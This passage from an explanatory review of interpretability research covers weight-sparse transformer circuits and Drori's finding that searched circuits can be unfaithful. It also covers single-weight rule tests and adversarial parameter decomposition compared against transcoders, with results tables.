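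To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that kept the task loss at 0.15 with all other units frozen at their average activations. They counted the connections in each circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

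Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so the method is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

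The best evidence about mechanism comes from testing predictions based on the circuits. In one model, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head uses this average to decide whether a list is nested. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment caused the opposite mistake.

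It may be possible to read the simplest of these circuits from the weights alone. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their account have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

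They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every sublayer. Changing the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. This shows that the two models represent the quotation mark in compatible ways, but not that they process it by the same steps.

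### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on children's stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The circuits looked readable, but several checks suggested that the search had found computations that the full model doesn't perform.

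As a check, Drori made up a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units to reach a similar loss. Removing units can evidently create an ability that the full model had no reason to learn.

In other circuits, the parts behaved differently than they did in the full model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit worked only because its remaining units responded to names and almost nothing else. Another unit separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

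The circuits also failed to predict behaviour on new prompts. Drori searched for circuits using sentences with one male and one female name. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name, but a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mainly use the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

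Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, not necessarily sparse training. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Part of the problem is normalisation, which can amplify a weak signal once most other signals are removed. Keeping the full model's normalisation factors made the circuits much larger, and it improved their predictions for same-gender sentences in the larger model but worsened them in the smaller one.

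A test of single weights avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the model in place. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

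If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at positions where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. To meet the standard, a rule had to apply to at most half of all positions, with a recovery of at least 0.75 from restoring the weight at those positions and at most 0.25 from restoring it everywhere else. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that reliably met this standard on new text.

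| Model | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to describe, but most still have no short description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

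### Splitting the model's own weights

In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that the circuits were misleading because a search that can remove many units at once can choose units whose effects cancel, and so reach almost any result. If one unit adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though each one matters. He proposed removing random or deliberately damaging combinations instead.

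Parameter decomposition uses this kind of test as its training objective. The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, wrote a network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network. This took too much memory for anything but small models. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them by removing them at random, mostly in toy models.

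Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary and applied the method to a complete small language model. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c reads from direction v_c and writes to direction u_c, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. For every token, a second network assigns each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a factor m_c anywhere from g_c to 1 and compares the resulting predictions with the original model's. A piece therefore stays intact if its importance is 1 and may be partly or completely removed if its importance is 0.

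Some of the factors are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the output as much as possible. The loss also penalises the number of important pieces, how often each is important, and the size of Δ. The objective still measures only the model's output, but under a very wide range of changes to the weights. This rules out a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example, because such pieces could reproduce the output one at a time but would disrupt it whenever several were present.

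The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces, of which about 10,000 are ever important and about 205 are important on an average token. Depending on the factors, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.72 and 3.02. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after only 8% of its training compute, so at the upper end of this range the model is substantially less capable.

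The decomposition is also vulnerable to an adversary that optimises the factors for many steps. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary can combine traces of interference from pieces that normally do nothing. They don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model.

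VPD also covers attention, which transcoders leave out. In layer 1, the fixed weights between one query piece and one key piece were strongly positive at short distances in several heads, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. An intervention confirmed this prediction about the original model. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

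### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP sublayers at once. VPD raised the loss less at a given level of sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or active parameters. But they had trained VPD on the model's final predictions, and the transcoders only on the outputs of MLP sublayers.

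They therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions as well. This requires choosing whether each transcoder reads the residual stream as altered by the earlier transcoders, so that their errors carry over, or the clean residual stream of the original model. A third protocol replaces only one MLP sublayer at a time. A faithful replacement should do about equally well under all three. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD under the two protocols that replace every MLP.

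| Method | Tested with errors carried over | Tested with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors carried over | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile. Their rise was 0.13 to 0.19 when they were tested one at a time and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under the third protocol too.

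With matched training, VPD no longer has the lowest loss, but it is more stable. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of each imitating its own MLP. This is good evidence that training on final predictions can make transcoders less faithful, but weaker evidence about the transcoders in most published work. Those are trained on an MLP's true inputs and outputs, so their training doesn't reward compensating for errors elsewhere.

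VPD always used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a stricter count than the one above, when the number available ranged from half to four times the standard. The transcoders used nearly all the features they had. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%.

Ordinary transcoders gave more consistent results than VPD when retrained from a different random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each unit with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, both trained in the usual way with about 4,000 features per layer. For VPD, it was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful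 decompositions.

Because the pieces belong to the model's own matrices, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one piece that is active at the start of emoticons, and the model began to complete them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues had also picked an example that involved few pieces, so the edit is a proof of concept.

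### Interference between the pieces

Splitting the model's own matrices doesn't remove the bottleneck between layers. Turner and colleagues point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that parameter components have virtual weights too, with similar kinds of interference. If piece c writes to the residual stream and piece c′ in a later layer reads from it, their virtual weight, apart from normalisation, is

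v_c′ · u_c

This is the same calculation as for transcoder features, so unrelated pieces can also overlap by chance. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the largest of 1,000 weights between pieces with random directions of length 1 would be about 0.12. VPD's training makes it possible to remove the pieces that are unimportant on a given token, but it doesn't require the weights between unrelated pieces to be small.

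VPD also leaves the original neurons between the two matrices of each MLP, so no single fixed weight describes how a piece of the first matrix affects a piece of the second. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients on particular texts to trace influence between pieces, and they acknowledge that the graphs don't explain how the pieces combine. Their preliminary measurements suggest that the interactions at the neurons may be simpler than the worst case.
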